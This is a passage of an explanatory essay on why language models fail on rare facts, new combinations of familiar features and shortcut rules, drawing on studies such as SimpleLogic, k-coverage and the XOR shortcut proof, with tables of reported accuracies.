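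The Good–Turing method can estimate the share of future draws whose kinds have been seen exactly once. Suppose that 60 kinds occurred exactly twice among the 1,000 draws. They account for 120 draws, and if any one of these is set aside, its kind occurs once among the other 999. So about 12 percent of future draws will be of such kinds. A learner that does not memorize single examples could get all of these wrong, in addition to any errors on the 15 percent of draws that are of entirely new kinds.

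### When the data did contain the fact

Unlike the algorithm in Kalai and Vempala's proof, real language models don't retain everything that appears only once in their training data. Several studies have measured how much repetition is required.

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often numbers appear in the Pile, a public training corpus, and gave arithmetic problems to models trained on it. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 35.9 percent of multiplications right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on problems with the most common tenth of numbers than on those with the least common tenth. For addition, average accuracy was 88.2 percent and the gap was 16.8 points. The least common numbers were rare only by comparison, since even they occurred millions of times in the corpus.

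Part of that gap may reflect difficulty, since small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply. A cipher test in *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) avoids this problem because the decoding steps are the same whatever the message. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13 percent when it was an improbable one.

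In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a factual quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25 percent on questions with about 10 such documents to over 55 percent on questions with about 10,000. People with access to the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions weren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many documents, which is good evidence that the documents caused the earlier success.

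The pattern persists in newer models. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, used the OLMo 2 models, whose entire training corpus is public. They wrote multiple-choice questions about frequently mentioned entities and about entities whose names their search had found exactly once. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

| OLMo 2 model | Accuracy on frequent entities | Accuracy on entities found once | Gap |
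|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 86.5% | 53.6% | 32.9 points |
| 13 billion parameters | 87.7% | 60.9% | 26.8 points |
| 32 billion parameters | 92.2% | 68.2% | 24.0 points |

The models clearly learned something from a single mention, and the larger models benefited more. But the largest model still got nearly a third of the rare questions wrong, and asking the models to reason step by step left a similar gap. The search matched exact names, so it may have missed indirect mentions.

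Ye and colleagues also had the models judge their own answers. The largest model's judgments were right 92 percent of the time for frequent entities and 67 percent for rare ones. It would have scored about the same by approving every answer, so these figures are little evidence that it could identify when to abstain.

### Missing facts or failed recall?

A model may fail on a rare fact because it didn't store the fact during training, or because the question doesn't prompt the model to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions, which used two wordings and asked about the fact in both directions.

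GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as large a share of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages (94.5 percent) as from the most-viewed fifth (99.5 percent). But it recalled only 63.3 percent of the stored facts from the obscure pages, compared with 84.6 percent from the popular ones. Reasoning before answering reduced this gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Reasoning models also do better on *ShadowBench* (2026), but the frontier models it tested were still more accurate on popular entities than on obscure ones in every category.

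Aijaz and colleagues tested five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, a source that open models' training data routinely include. They counted a fact as unknown if fewer than two of a model's eight answers were right. Depending on the model and language, 67 to 93 percent of the facts were unknown. In Arabic, the share of known facts was only 12.9 percent for the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, up from 6.5 percent for the 12-billion-parameter version. Reasoning raised the smaller version's share to 9.0 percent.

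The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Calderon and colleagues found that only the strongest commercial models had stored nearly all the facts tested, and those facts were relatively prominent. Aijaz and colleagues tested smaller models on much more obscure material. They interpret most of the failures as missing knowledge, but they didn't try prompting with the original passage, so some of the facts may have been stored. Either way, a user who simply asks the question gets a wrong answer, even though the right page was in the training data.

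Models can also get a rare fact wrong, even when they know it, if a more common association competes with it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a physicist who did not formulate special relativity can't be Einstein, but a model may still answer "Einstein" because his name so often appears with the theory. Across 2,925 questions and eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37 percent when the models had to choose between the two names. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact alone. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to the frequency of the competing associations, which is plausible but hard to check because most of these models'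 training data are private.

Making models larger has helped with rare facts, but it takes a lot of compute. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that competitive accuracy on questions about rare facts might take a quadrillion parameters. Gains since then suggest that better training and reasoning can achieve part of this improvement in far smaller models.

Letting the model look up documents addresses the problem more directly, since the search can put a fact that appeared only once in training into the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues found that this greatly reduced how much accuracy depended on training frequency when the search found a relevant document, although the search systems worked somewhat better for common facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds that a model trained to guess will still guess when the search finds nothing. Search may also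 not help with errors that don't come from a missing fact. For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials.

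## If every feature of a task was in training, are its combinations covered?

Every part of an input can be common in the training data even if the parts have never appeared together. This was almost certainly the case for a 15-puzzle whose starting position was the solved board.

Suppose a task has ten features, each with five possible values. That makes 50 values, and five training examples can include them all: the first example gives every feature its first value, the second gives every feature its second value, and so on. Feature coverage is then complete. But the same five examples include only a fifth of the possible pairs of values, and almost none of the full combinations:

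| What has to occur in training | Number | Included in the five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 50 | 50 (100%) |
| Pairs of values | 1,125 | 225 (20%) |
| Triples of values | 15,000 | 600 (4%) |
| Full combinations | 9,765,625 | 5 (0.00005%) |

Combination coverage is the extent to which pairs, triples or larger sets of feature values occur together in the training data. Engineers also use it as a score. More data can cover all the pairs and triples and still miss most of the full combinations. A task with ten features that each take five values has about 9.8 million full combinations, so a million different examples would leave out about 90 percent of them. With twenty such features, there would be about 95 trillion. To be reliable on such a task, a model must get most combinations right without having seen them.

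### Learning by substitution

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, studied one way a model might do this. In their simplest task, the model gets three tokens and has to answer with a fourth. A first table turns the first two tokens into an intermediate value, and a second table turns that value and the third token into the answer:

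answer = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃).

The researchers filled both tables at random, so there were no patterns such as "the order doesn't matter" to exploit. The model saw the inputs and answers but not the intermediate values.

Some unseen answers are still possible to work out. If two pairs of tokens have the same intermediate value, swapping one pair for the other never changes the answer. Suppose the training data consist of the first three rows of this table:

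| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
| A B 1 | red |
| C D 1 | red |
| A B 2 | blue |
| C D 2 | ? |

"A B 1" and "C D 1" both give red. If "A B" and "C D" are interchangeable, "C D 2" must give the same answer as "A B 2", which is blue.

Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and give the same answer in all of them. Their substitution graph has a point for every possible input and a line between any two inputs that differ only by a swap of k-equivalent fragments. An input is in the k-coverage of the training data if a path connects it to a training example.

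With k = 1, a line joins C D 2 to A B 2, so C D 2 is covered. C D 3 is not, because its only line leads to A B 3, which isn't in the training data either. With k = 2, one shared context is too few, so the lines disappear and C D 2 is no longer covered. Adding A B 3 → green and C D 3 → green to the training data would supply a second shared context, and C D 2 would be covered again. k-coverage depends only on the data, so a program can compute it before anyone trains a model.

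The main experiment used 50 tokens, so each table had 2,500 entries. The researchers allowed 70 percent of each table to occur in training, which left a pool of about 61,000 possible inputs, and drew training sets of various sizes from it. The in-distribution test items came from the same pool. Their combinations were new, but both table entries each item needed had occurred in training.

With 5,000 training examples, about 8 percent of the pool, every in-distribution test item is covered at k = 1, so a learner that needed only one shared context would get them all right. The GPT-2-type models that Chang and colleagues trained from scratch needed many more examples. With 10,000, their accuracy on an item rose strongly with the highest k at which that item was covered. Accuracy on items covered only at low k improved late, even over 50,000 passes through the data, and accuracy on items outside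 the coverage stayed at the 2 percent expected from guessing. The models began to solve the whole in-distribution test only at around 20,000 examples.

Coincidence probably explains part of this. With random tables and 50 tokens, two fragments have the same intermediate value about one time in fifty, and two fragments with different intermediate values still agree in any one context about one time in fifty. A single agreement is therefore about as likely to be a coincidence as a real equivalence, but two agreements without a disagreement nearly always indicate a real equivalence.

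Chang and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with rare combinations in real data. These inputs are in-distribution, but in practice they are outside the coverage because so few contexts support the necessary substitutions.

### How much data the combinations need

Chang and colleagues also prove how much data a learner of this kind needs. With n tokens, it can get the entire in-distribution test right, with high probability, once the number of training examples reaches roughly

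n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k,

ignoring logarithmic factors. For k of 2 or more, they also prove that some two-step tasks can't be learned this way with less. The exponent is 2.25 for k = 2 and approaches 2.5 as k grows. In the experiments it was 2.26.

The number of table entries grows as n², and the number of possible inputs as n³. Doubling the number of tokens therefore gives four times as many entries to cover at least once and eight times as many possible inputs, while the models needed about 4.8 times as much training data. So the models didn't need to be trained on every combination, but the data they needed grew faster than the amount required just to cover each feature. The exponent for training data hardly changed between models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, gave a similar result.

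Some tasks are harder because one variable affects the answer in two ways. For example, a patient's kidney function can affect both which drug is suitable and what dose to give. Chang and colleagues modelled this by feeding the second token directly into both steps. Two fragments with the same intermediate value are then interchangeable only if they also have the same second token, which splits the evidence into many small groups. GPT-2 failed to solve this version even with 50,000 training examples, which was most of the pool, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did not do significantly better. Accuracy reached 96 percent after 36,000 passes through the data, but the model still had separate internal representations of each intermediate value for different second tokens.

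On a three-step task, training a model to write the intermediate values before the answer cut the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of tokens multiplied the required data by about 3.4 instead of 6. Tasks with two, three and five steps then had nearly the same exponent, which is consistent with the model learning each step as a separate small task. But writing out the steps did not fully solve the task in which one token acts in two ways.

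These results describe the limits of substitution, but a model may generalize in other ways. Chang and colleagues mention that it could use a general property of an operation, such as addition giving the same result in either order, or reuse one operation at several steps. Their random tables rule out both, but on a task with more structure, a model may still get the right answer for an input outside the k-coverage.

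### New sequences of familiar operations

In Chang's experiments, the task stayed the same and only the inputs were new. With computer programs and multi-step instructions, the sequence of operations can be new too. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small models to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters, then tested them on sequences that were not in the training data.

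The researchers began with six operations that each replace every letter with another according to a random table. Models trained only on final outputs scored zero on unseen sequences, at every length from two to six operations, even though the training data included 80 percent of the possible sequences. When the researchers padded the sequences with an operation that does nothing, the same kind of model scored almost perfectly. Padding helped because "do nothing, X, Y" has the same effect as "X, do nothing, Y", so most of the new test sequences did the same thing as some training sequence.

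Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences composition equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs. This is common with more natural operations. For example, sorting a string and then picking its most frequent letter gives the same result as picking the letter first and then "sorting" it. The researchers measured the share of test sequences with an equivalent in the training data and varied it for a second set of operations, which included sorting, extracting vowels and joining strings:

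| Share of equivalences common to training and test | Accuracy on unseen sequences |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

In this experiment, two sequences counted as equivalent if they gave the same output on just 1 percent of random strings. When the researchers required 95 percent agreement, models scored 84 percent on a test that supposedly shared no equivalences with training, so partial overlaps evidently helped. Sequences in the same equivalence group also tended to end with the same operations, so separating the groups may have made the test unfamiliar in other ways. The result for the random letter tables is easier to interpret, because the researchers split those sequences at random and accuracy was still zero.

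Models trained to write out every intermediate string did far better, with near-perfect scores on unseen sequences of the same length. But they still depended on what Pruthi and colleagues call module coverage, which is how well the positions and neighbours of each operation in training match those in the test. For each position in the sequence, their measure adds up

p_test × ln(p_test / p_train)

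over all the operations, where p is the frequency of an operation in that position, and then averages over positions. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the frequencies match. It is infinite if the test puts an operation somewhere it never occurred in training. A second measure does the same for pairs of neighbouring operations.

Accuracy fell steadily as the position measure rose, whether or not models wrote out their steps. Changes in the pairs did little harm with the random letter tables unless they were extreme, but did more with the natural operations. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that the equivalences encourage. Some models gave the right final string after wrong intermediate ones, and a model can learn a wrong rule of this kind even when the training distribution gives every case some probability.

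Pruthi and colleagues also looked for composition equivalence in a real benchmark, LiveCodeBench, which contains several programs for the same function. They fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B to predict a program's output. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs for the functions in the test, and only minimally when it did not. The pattern held when they replaced the function names with random strings. Accuracy on a few functions improved without any equivalent program in the fine-tuning data, and they acknowledge that real programs differ in too many ways to show that equivalence was the only cause.

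If many of the new combinations in a test have the same overall effect as combinations in the training data, a good score is weak evidence that the model can handle a combination with a new effect.

### The dispute over chain-of-thought

Chain-of-thought is the text a model writes step by step before its answer. In principle, it lets a model handle a new combination by doing familiar steps one at a time. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that chain-of-thought works well only when the problem is close to the training data.

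The main experiments use two operations on short strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The researchers trained models from scratch on pairs of operations, with the steps written out. On pairs seen in training, the models were right 100 percent of the time. The researchers then trained models on three of the four possible pairs and tested them on the fourth, "move the first letter to the end, twice". These models got the whole response right 0.01 percent of the time. They wrote the intermediate reasoning correctly but almost always gave the wrong final answer.

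A model trained on only one order of the two different operations was then tested on the other order. Its written steps were always wrong, but its answers were always right because the two orders give the same result. This is another example of composition equivalence, and scoring only the answers would make it look like successful generalization.

Models failed on the kind of example missing from their training data, but learned it quickly when it made up only about 0.015 percent of the fine-tuning data. They also failed on strings one letter shorter or longer than those in training, and did worse when the researchers inserted meaningless tokens into the question.

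Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a theorem:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a sampling term,

where B is the largest possible error and Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. If the test consists entirely of a pair that never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least twice the largest possible error. The theorem therefore allows a model to fail on new combinations, but it gives no reason to expect failure. The case rests on the experiments.

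In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models, because the ability to reason appears only in much larger ones. He also argues that applying fixed operations in order is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and abandoning those that fail. His last objection is that the paper does not compare the models with people, who also struggle outside their own fields.

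The missing comparison matters for whether models "really" reason, but much less for whether their outputs are reliable. The objection about the task is stronger, because a model that can detect a mistake and try again may recover from some of these errors, and the experiments don't allow that.

The revised paper partly answers the objection about size. It reports similar patterns in models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B after fine-tuning on the letter tasks. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) provides some general evidence that small models are informative about larger ones. It compared models of 40 million to 760 million parameters across ten training distributions, and found that changes in the data affected small and large models similarly. However, it measured prediction loss on ordinary text, and its largest model is very small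 by current standards.

Narrow training seems a bigger problem than the size of the models. A model trained on only three pairs of operations has little evidence that the operations can occur in any order. Pruthi's models had just three layers, but they trained on a much wider range of sequences, up to 576 of the 720 possible orderings of six operations. When they wrote out their steps, they handled the remaining orderings almost perfectly. Small models can therefore learn to combine familiar operations in new ways, so Zhao and colleagues' results are better evidence about narrow training than about chain-of-thought in general.

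### When do models combine what they know?

Other studies also find that variety in the training data is important. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that standard neural networks learned to handle new combinations when they were made larger and trained on more data, but only if the training distribution covered enough of the task space. In experiments on images, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that success came from more diverse data rather than more data alone. They also tested two widely used vision models, DINO and CLIP, which did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

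The clearest positive result for language models comes from Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on five string operations, such as reversing and duplicating, and kept one operation out of every multi-step example. The model saw that operation only on its own. It then had to solve nine-step problems that could include it:

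| Operation seen only on its own | Accuracy with written steps | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 87.1% | 5.5% |
| Rotate | 80.1% | 9.7% |
| Deduplicate | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Duplicate | 66.7% | 3.4% |

The fine-tuning data never contained these combinations, yet with written steps the model could solve most of them. But it had practised combining the other four operations. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned it on single steps only, accuracy was 91.8 percent on three-step problems and 22.3 percent on nine-step problems. If each step had kept the same chance of success, accuracy on nine-step problems would have been about 77 percent. The individual steps must have become harder, perhaps because the model had trained on lists of one operation and was unfamiliar with long lists of remaining operations.

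Liang and colleagues prove that the error on a multi-step task is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on its steps. The constant depends on how many tokens the model writes per step, but not on the number of steps. In the basic version of the theorem, each step's error is averaged over the inputs that the step receives in the full task, so training the model on the step with other inputs may not make that error small.

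He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, put this gap into a formula. Under their assumptions,

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × error rate on single steps.

For each situation that can arise during the task, we add up its probabilities over all the steps and divide by its probability in the single-step training data. C is the largest of these ratios. If the training data match the full task exactly, C equals the number of steps. But if a situation has a 2 percent chance of arising at each of ten steps and makes up only 0.1 percent of the training data, C is at least 200. In that case, even a single-step error rate of 0.5 percent gives no guarantee about the whole task.

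Their experiments fit this account. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct outputs, to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on operations such as inserting an item into a list. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences, and worked about as well for single operations as training on those directly. A small trial with requests that need several software tools showed the same pattern.

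*OMEGA* (2025) reports something similar in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69 percent on each of two skills, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both.

A few combined examples may be enough for a model to start learning to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models to solve chains of three to five problems if they had already seen worked examples with two. Without those examples, it gave no improvement, even though the models had the individual skills. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) is closer to Yuan's result. It taught models the component skills first, then used reinforcement learning on combined questions. These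 models performed better on longer chains than models given supervised training on combined questions.

Training on short combinations does seem to help with longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. Accuracy rose from 40.3 to 69.4 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58.5 to 78.4 percent for one with 30 billion.

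The strongest models today have had far broader training than any of these, much of it with written steps, so they can probably handle many combinations they have never seen. It is harder to know which ones. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to produce solutions with structures absent from training, but they remained weaker on expressions with most of the operations on the right-hand side, such as a − (b × (c + d)), than on others of the same depth.

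## Can a model see the whole problem space and still learn the wrong rule?

A model can learn the wrong rule even if its training distribution gives every possible input some probability. Training favours whatever produces correct answers on the examples, and a wrong rule can produce nearly as many correct answers as the right one.

Suppose a training set has a million yes-or-no questions, and a simple rule gives the right answer to 999,000 of them. This rule is a shortcut, meaning that it works on most training inputs but isn't the task's actual rule. The other 1,000 questions are exceptions, where only the rule that defines the task gives the right answer.

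Training typically reduces a loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If a model that follows either rule gives its chosen answer a probability of 99.9 percent, the losses are:

| Model | Loss on ordinary questions | Loss on exceptions | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Follows the shortcut | 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.008 |
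| Follows the right rule | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The shortcut removes 98.9 percent of the loss from guessing, and the right rule removes 99.9 percent. Networks also learn from small batches, and a batch of 64 has about a 6 percent chance of containing an exception, so roughly 94 percent of training steps provide no reason to prefer the right rule. If the shortcut is easier to learn, the model may learn it first, and switching to the right rule would then reduce the loss only slightly. The model could also remove the remaining loss by memorizing the 1,000 exceptions, which wouldn't help with new ones.

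A random held-out test of 10,000 questions would include about ten exceptions, so the shortcut would score about 99.9 percent. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, concludes that the usual practice of setting aside a fifth of the data for testing cannot detect shortcuts, because they are equally common in the training and test data. That is slightly too strong for this example, since the test results would include the ten errors, but a developer who sees ten errors in 10,000 has no particular reason to suspect a common cause.

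### The SimpleLogic experiment

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) give the clearest demonstration in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They trained BERT, an early Google language model, on a set of logic puzzles called SimpleLogic.

Each puzzle has some facts, some rules and a question. For example, the facts might be that Alice is kind and calm, the rules "if kind and calm, then happy" and "if happy, then proud", and the question whether Alice is proud. The answer is yes if this follows from the facts and rules, and no otherwise. A method called forward chaining always finds the answer. It applies every rule whose conditions are met, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. In this example, the first round gives "happy" and the second gives "proud", so the puzzle has a depth of two.

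The problem space is small and well defined. A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, has at most four times as many rules as adjectives, and has a depth of 0 to 6. Each rule has one to three conditions. The wording follows a fixed template and the meanings of the adjectives don't matter, so the task requires no background knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT can represent the correct rule by choosing its numerical settings by hand. In their construction, the first layer parses the text and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. The layer looks up whether each condition of a rule is already established, and gets a value between 0.8 and 1 if it is and between 0 and 0.2 if it isn't. For a rule with conditions a, b and c, it then computes

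10 × [max(0, a + b + c − 2.3) − max(0, a + b + c − 2.4)].

If all three conditions hold, their sum is at least 2.4 and the result is 1; otherwise the sum is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. A network with n layers can solve every puzzle up to depth n − 2 this way. The hand-built 12-layer BERT solved every puzzle up to depth 10, so a trained BERT that fails at depth 6 doesn't fail for lack of capacity.

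Zhang and colleagues generated training puzzles with two methods. They avoided picking uniformly from all possible puzzles because over 99.99 percent of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. The "rules-first" method randomly picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills in the puzzle, and then works out the answer. The "answers-first" method randomly chooses which adjectives are true of Alice, then draws facts and rules consistent with those choices. Either method can produce every SimpleLogic puzzle, so the two distributions have the same support.

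The researchers generated 80,000 puzzles of each depth with each method and held some back for testing. They also trained a model on a mixture of puzzles from both methods, then tested it on puzzles from a variant of the answers-first method that tends to allow more alternative proofs. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
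| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Answers-first variant | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

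The model trained on rules-first puzzles scored at least 95.5 percent on its own distribution at every depth, but only 57.3 percent on answers-first puzzles of depth 6. BERT can learn those puzzles, since a model trained on them scored 99.0 percent. A model trained on both kinds did well on both, but its accuracy again fell almost to chance when the puzzles changed slightly.

The 560,000 puzzles are a minute fraction of the space, so the rules-first training set probably contained hardly any puzzles that resembled the answers-first ones. Most real training sets have the same limitation. The training puzzles still included every depth and the full range of sizes, so coverage was excellent by any ordinary check. A model that had learned forward chaining would not have needed to see closely similar puzzles in training to solve the answers-first ones.

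### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a puzzle can never make a provable statement unprovable, so extra rules can only make "yes" more likely. The answer is "yes" for 49.9 percent of the rules-first puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7 percent of those with 80 rules. A model can therefore do better than chance just by counting rules.

More facts also make "yes" more likely, while longer rules make it less likely because they have more conditions to meet. Combining these clues makes them much stronger. For rules-first puzzles with 15 facts, the answer is yes 90.8 percent of the time. If the average rule length is also within a narrow range, this rises to 97.5 percent, and if there are also exactly 58 rules, to 99.1 percent. A model that always answered yes to such puzzles would appear to reason almost perfectly.

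To test whether BERT was using the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced set of rules-first puzzles, in which half the answers were yes for any number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the original model's accuracy dropped from 95.5 percent on the original puzzles to 88.3 percent on the balanced ones. A model trained on the balanced puzzles scored 97.0 percent on the original kind and 94.4 percent on the balanced kind. The balanced puzzles therefore seem slightly harder, but this explains only part of the drop. The balanced training also raised accuracy on answers-first puzzles of depth 6 from 57.3 to 68.1 percent. Removing one shortcut helped, but the remaining errors suggest there were others.

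Removing all of them this way isn't practical. Suppose a share p of the puzzles with some combination of features have the answer yes, where p is more than half. Balancing them means discarding most of the yes puzzles, which leaves a share of 2(1 − p). The developer therefore has to generate

1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many puzzles to end up with the same number. For the three combinations above, that is about 5.5, 20 and 56 times as many. Zhang and colleagues argue that the possible features are countless, and that some are too complex for people to identify.

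### Newer models on logic problems

Later work weakened these shortcuts without discarding puzzles. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small models with a more modern design on rules-first puzzles and tested them on answers-first ones. They created pairs of puzzles that look nearly identical but have opposite answers, for example by deleting a rule that the proof needs and adding a useless one. This cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019.

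Vompa and Tammet also trained models to write out the steps of forward chaining and to answer directly. At the depths used in training, this raised the accuracy of direct answers by an average of 18.9 percentage points. The paired puzzles added another 7.1 points for models that had this training, but made almost no difference for models that didn't. They suggest that a model that depends entirely on shortcuts may have nothing else to learn from once the shortcuts are gone. With 128 layers instead of 8, direct answers became about as accurate as written-out reasoning, though only up to the trained depth of 6. They acknowledge that these are toy models and that the pairs don't remove more complex shortcuts.

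Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4-turbo problems adapted from SimpleLogic and accepted only complete, valid proofs. On problems that needed 12 rules, it succeeded 96.5 percent of the time when the rules appeared in the order of the proof, and 76.0 to 84.5 percent in other orders. The order makes no logical difference, so GPT-4-turbo was evidently not applying forward chaining dependably. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the effect of order comes from the training text or from such models' left-to-right processing of text.

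*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on problems with depths of up to 22. Only one rule could establish each conclusion, so the models never had to choose between routes. All eight were close to perfect at shallow depths, but most were near chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, with 67 percent at depth 20. Part of the difficulty is length, because the deepest problems run to about 62,000 tokens. But even with length held fixed, the average accuracy of four open models fell from 85.5 percent at depth 0 to 68.3 percent at depth 10.

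Several models increasingly answered "unprovable" as the problems got deeper. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly called 97 of the 100 provable statements unprovable. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements, but its reasoning summaries identified the missing fact in only 34 of these cases. These models' training data is private, so the study can't show whether they learned to answer "unprovable" as a shortcut.

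A model that writes out its reasoning can still learn shortcuts. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), researchers planted signals that matched the right answer throughout training, such as whether the final answer appeared at an odd or even position in the written reasoning. When the signal stopped matching the answer, models trained on written reasoning usually followed the signal. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) found that small models trained on arithmetic relied more on skipping steps when a problem's numbers offered a shortcut.

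### Why training can favour the shortcut

Training may never correct a shortcut, even when the data contains exceptions that contradict it. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved this for a simple network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*.

Each input in their model is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The right answer depends only on the first two:

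y = −x₁x₂.

The right answer is +1 if the first two numbers in the input differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as XOR. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the right answer for most inputs and the opposite for a minority share λ of inputs. The remaining numbers are random noise. Every training label is correct, and the training distribution includes both the inputs where the shortcut works and those where it fails.

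The researchers analysed a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting a network's settings a little after each batch of examples. If the minority is small enough, the network's accuracy approaches 100 percent on the majority and 0 percent on the minority as d grows. This happens even with enough training for the network to learn XOR if the shortcut weren't there.

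The third number predicts the answer by itself, so at the start of training nearly every batch pushes the network towards using it. Neither of the first two numbers predicts anything alone, so the initial push towards XOR is weaker by a factor of about √d. The network's reliance on the shortcut and on XOR then grows roughly exponentially, and the shortcut stays ahead. Once the network classifies the majority examples with confidence, they contribute almost nothing to the loss and stop strengthening XOR as well. The minority examples are too rare to make up for this.

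The theorem requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as d grows, and it covers a limited amount of training. In simulations with a larger, constant minority, the shortcut grew at first and then weakened, and the network learned XOR and eventually classified both groups perfectly. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealized network with a single unit, in which XOR grows at a rate of

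2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

after the shortcut has taken hold. The rate is about 0.40 with a minority of 10 percent and about 0.014 with a minority of 0.1 percent, as in the example of the million questions. More training could therefore fix the problem in principle, but XOR would grow nearly 30 times more slowly with the smaller minority. These figures don't carry over directly to large networks, although the advantage of a clue that works by itself may well do so.

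### When the data cannot choose between rules

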